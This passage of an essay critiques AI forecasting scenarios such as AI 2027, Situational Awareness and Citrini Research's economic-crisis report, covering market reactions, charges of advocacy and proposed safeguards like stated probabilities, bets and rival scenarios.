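Mistakes about China matter more when a scenario encourages a race, because a government may spend heavily to beat a rival that is not trying as hard as the scenario suggests. The AI Futures Project admits that it isn't expert on China, and the concentrated national effort it described for mid-2026 has not appeared. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade away, as clearly wrong. His strategy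 assumed that America could hold its lead by protecting its secrets, which is harder to do and less useful if freely available models stay close to the frontier.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, racing kills everyone, so a reader who takes the scenario as an argument for racing has ignored that ending. The other ending weakens this defense, because the United States slows down briefly, keeps its lead and gets a superintelligence it can control. Aschenbrenner recommends something similar. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a better response to the concern about encouraging a race because it describes a slowdown that includes China. Any scenario with only two endings, in which one country must either race or win slowly, makes negotiation look less realistic than it may be.

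### The Citrini report and the stock market

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which James van Geelen and Alap Shah published through Citrini Research in February 2026, is the clearest case of a scenario that seems to have had an immediate effect. It describes an economic crisis, not extinction. In the scenario, AI agents take over white-collar work, starting with services that charge people to handle tedious tasks. They take over travel booking early, then financial advice, tax preparation and routine legal work. Highly paid professionals lose their jobs and move into gig work, which pushes down everyone else's wages. Software companies default on their loans, and households struggle to pay their mortgages. American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from its peak.

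The report was labeled a scenario, not a prediction. Millions of people viewed it within days, and shares in major technology and financial firms fell. Newspapers including the *Wall Street Journal* linked the fall to the report.

If the report caused the fall in share prices, that would be strong evidence that disclaimers do little, in line with Green and Brock's finding that labelling a story as fiction hardly changes its effect. But the fall's timing, soon after publication, doesn't prove that the report caused it, because investors were already nervous about AI and other news came out in the same days. A stronger test would compare the kinds of company that lose out in the report with similar companies that it doesn't mention. If shares in travel agents and lenders fell much more than those of other firms with the same exposure to the economy, the report would be the likely cause. The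 *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese investors and analysts were unconcerned by the report, although they could read the same text.

Economists objected to the argument itself. The *Economist* said that the report got its economics wrong, and the *Financial Times* ran an article headlined "The 'extreme and improbable' economics of Citrini's AI report". The weakest part is probably "Ghost GDP", the report's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. In national accounts, the value of everything produced equals the income that people and companies earn from producing it. If workers earn less and output still grows, others must be earning more, and they will spend the money, invest it or lend it to someone who does.

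The report's defenders can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that rich people spend a smaller share of their income than everyone else, so moving income from workers to the owners of AI companies can reduce demand. But output would then stop growing too, because companies don't keep increasing production of goods they can't sell. Falling prices, lower interest rates and government payments to the unemployed would also work against a collapse. The scenario is possible only if all of these are too weak or too slow, and each such assumption makes it less probable, as in the eight-step calculation.

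No regulator appears to have changed a rule in response. So if the report did move prices, it influenced investors but not the government, perhaps because the consequences of being wrong are very different for each. An investor can sell shares in a minute on a 5% chance of disaster and buy them back the next day. A regulator needs a legal power, a proposal and enough evidence to defend it, and the report supplied none of these. The losses were unlikely to be permanent if the underlying businesses had not changed, but anyone who sold at the bottom would have missed any recovery.

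### Forecasting, advocacy and publicity

Some critics think scenarios are disguised advocacy. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers *AI 2027* a narrative masquerading as forecasting, and the economist Tyler Cowen says it should have been submitted to a journal. Titotal suspected that *AI 2027* spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. A technical appendix reassures many readers, though few check it.

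Lifland's exchange with the critics gives this charge some support. He acknowledged that the timelines supplement never said prominently that it relied on many judgement calls. He was reluctant to add a warning because he thought it might lead people outside his intellectual community to dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. Concern about how persuasive the forecast would be therefore affected how the team presented its uncertainty.

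Replying to readers of his blog, Kokotajlo said the group's "top priority is being correct". Explaining its ideas clearly to a wide audience came second, and reaching powerful people was "maybe third". Its behaviour mostly fits these priorities. A group that only wanted to alarm the public would not have paid a critic for finding mistakes, graded itself at 65%, or announced mid-campaign that AGI would probably come later than it had thought. This suggests that the group is sincere, though its fears could still have influenced the numbers it chose.

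The group has also moved closer to advocacy. *AI 2027* recommended nothing, while *Plan A* is a policy proposal and Kokotajlo has asked the Senate for specific limits on AI research. Forecasters are entitled to policy opinions, but an earlier forecast date now helps the group argue for its own proposals, so outside checks on that date matter more than they did in 2025.

Critics also argue that frightening scenarios are free advertising for AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to attract investors. Companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Some executives have called for a slower pace in the same week that they announced new models, which fits this criticism.

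It fits Kokotajlo poorly. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat. The limits on AI research that he now wants would hardly help the companies. He also told the senators how to check whether the companies' promises are sincere. A real slowdown, he said, would show up in the data as slower progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

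The motive is harder to dismiss where money is involved. Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund named after his essay, and Citrini sells research to investors, so both benefit from attention. This doesn't make either document wrong, and an investor who backs a forecast with money has a reason to care about its accuracy. But readers should know who would gain from being believed. A sincere warning can also help companies that its author opposes. If *AI 2027* persuaded some investors that OpenAI or its rivals would soon automate most work, it may have raised money for the race it warned about.

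### Proposed safeguards

The simplest remedy for false precision is to state probabilities beside the story. A scenario could include estimates of the chance that superintelligence arrives by the given date, the chance that its makers lose control of it, and the much lower chance that events follow the plot. Lifland gave such an estimate for the AI systems' goals, but in an interview 16 months after publication. A reader of the AI Futures Project's January post also suggested using a consistent vocabulary for degrees of likelihood, as intelligence agencies do, so that "likely" means the same thing each time. People absorbed in a story may ignore the numbers, but journalists and officials could quote them.

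Current forecasts should be as easy to find as old ones. One sceptic told Kokotajlo that high confidence in 2027 had become his "claim to fame" whether he liked it or not, and proposed a tracker on the front page. The *AI 2027* site now links to the latest forecasts from its foreword. This helps visitors to the site, but not people who know only the video or the title.

Forecasters can also commit in advance to what would change their minds. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts, which makes it harder for its author to change the standard later. Bets work similarly. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted an even $100 bet that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2028. In another bet, the researcher Jan Kulveit will pay $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's 2021 post, and will receive $100 if it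 doesn't. Kulveit needs at least an eight in nine chance of winning to break even, so he must have been very confident that the new scenario would do worse. Outsiders will judge both bets, which is better than having the group grade itself.

Peer review is a more traditional check, but it suits scenarios less well. Referees could have found the problem with the superexponential curve before publication, which would have been valuable, but they could not have determined whether a Chinese spy will steal a model in early 2027. A journal might also have taken a year to publish a scenario that covers less than three years. Publishing the code and paying people who found errors revealed the same problem within about two months, though almost a million people had already visited the site.

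Rival scenarios would show readers more vividly than a probability does that the future is not settled. Kokotajlo and colleagues encouraged people to write them and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. In one early response, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion until the 2030s. But it is hard to get people to read such scenarios. No video about a future in which AI progress is somewhat slower than expected and governments cope reasonably well has had 10 million views. Newspapers and broadcasters that cover a frightening scenario could present a serious rival beside it, and officials could ask for at least two scenarios before a briefing.

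Kokotajlo proposes scenario scrutiny, which tests a policy by writing a story in which it succeeds. Writing the story forces the policy's supporters to say who does what, which exposes any reliance on an unlikely act of generosity or on technology that doesn't exist. *Plan A* was meant to pass this test. Kokotajlo explained the method on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, where he also discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt his plan.

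One reader of the AI Futures Project's post on the method argued that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause AI, inspect companies and overrule other people, and that many policies fail because nobody has that authority. Another thought it was a mistake to expect governments to follow their interests when President Trump's decisions on tariffs and export controls often seem to follow his mood. Kokotajlo answered that a plan loses marks if it requires a major actor to act against its incentives, but does not automatically fail if its author can explain why the actor would do so.

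A story in which a policy succeeds has the same flaw as a detailed warning, because each added detail makes the outcome more convincing but less probable. A skilled writer can make even a doubtful policy appear to work. Having the policy's opponents write the story would be a harder test, since they would look for ways it could fail, such as China cheating, a company hiding its chips or a new president canceling the deal.
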